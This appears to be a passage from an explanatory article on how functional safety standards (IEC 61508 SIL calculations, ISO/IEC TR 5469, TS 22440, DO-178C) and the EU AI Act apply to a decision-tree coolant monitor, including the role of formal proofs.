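The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how often the plant needs the function and how much risk the owner can accept. Suppose the coolant would overheat once every five years without protection, and the owner accepts damage once in 1,000 years. The function can then be allowed to fail in at most one demand out of 200, a probability of 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2.

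Engineers calculate the failure probability largely from the hardware. Suppose a temperature sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault at a rate of 0.008 a year, and technicians test it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for six months on average, so the probability that the sensor is broken when the plant needs it is about

0.008 × 0.5 = 0.004.

Engineers call this yearly inspection a "proof test", but it has nothing to do with mathematical proof.

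If the computer adds 0.002 and the valve 0.003, they bring the total to 0.009, just within SIL 2. If an operator has to open the valve and fails to do so in time for one alarm in ten, the total rises to about 0.11, too high even for SIL 1. In this invented example, the operator contributes more than ten times as much to the risk as all the hardware, and no proof about the trees changes either contribution.

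A sensor can break at any time, but trees that contain an error give the same wrong output whenever they receive the same input, until someone changes the model. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure. The standard relies on careful development methods to limit such failures, and calls the confidence that these methods have worked "systematic capability".

A verified property belongs in the systematic capability part of a SIL claim. According to IEC, successful use of assurance points increases confidence that software meets the requirements of its SIL, and so raises its systematic capability. A proof of R1 therefore supports a SIL 2 claim by excluding one systematic failure, which is no alarm at 340 °C or more. The proof does not exclude other errors in the model, and it gives engineers no number to subtract from the 0.009.

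### What standards and law ask for

Of the documents on AI and functional safety, TR 5469 gives the most detail on machine learning. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their effect on safety, and the examples here apply those levels to the coolant plant.

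| Level | Role of the AI | Coolant example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, with automatic decisions possible | The trees open the emergency valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automatic decisions | The trees check whether the trip's sensor is healthy |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | The trees help engineers choose the trip limit |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The monitor warns an operator, who can often prevent a trip |
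| D | No effect on the safety function | The trees forecast maintenance costs on a separate computer |

If the plant has an independent trip at 360 °C, the monitor is probably at level C. A missed alarm then means the trip has to act more often, but doesn't by itself cause damage. If the same trees opened the emergency valve as part of the safety function, they would be at level A1, and the developer would need much stronger evidence. For levels A to C, the classification assumes that the model does not keep learning during operation.

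TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk enough.

A learned model could count as Class I if people could fully explain its behaviour. The coolant monitor, with its seven boxes, might qualify. Larger models probably would not, since according to the report even decision trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. An ensemble of 100 trees would more likely be in Class II, where a proof could be one of the additional methods.

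The report accepts that some level of formal proof is possible, but hardly for a whole AI application, because there is too much code. This objection is weaker for tree models, since a verifier can often analyse a whole ensemble. It still applies to the surrounding software that reads sensors and controls valves.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part follow-up, TS 22440, on the same subject. Part 1 will contain requirements, and its published scope covers methods and techniques in general without singling out formal proof. Developers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

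ISO/IEC's draft specification on checking AI systems is more favourable to formal methods, listing them with simulation and evaluation as approaches that complement testing. It also notes that IEC 61508 and the corresponding railway and road-vehicle standards recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. The draft went back to its committee after a vote in 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* shows a second version at the approval stage in February 2026.

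Aviation has gone further, at least for conventional software. Urban and Miné report that the standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 made it possible to certify software with formal methods in the 2010s. Developers can replace some tests with proofs, provided the methods are sound. A proof about the source code also counts for the compiled program only if the compilation is certified. A developer could export an ensemble as ordinary C code and meet both conditions, but nobody would have written a requirement for each leaf.

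The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A monitor that protects a power station could meet this definition, but a similar monitor in a paint factory would not be high-risk on that ground. The legal duties for these uses start in December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws start in August 2028. Both dates were postponed.

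The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose, and developers have to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It does not mention formal proof. A proof could support the case for robustness, but developers would still need statistics to show that a system meets the thresholds. The Act also requires human oversight that takes account of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. For the coolant monitor, this means considering operators who stop checking the gauges because no alarm has sounded, as well as those who ignore alarms.
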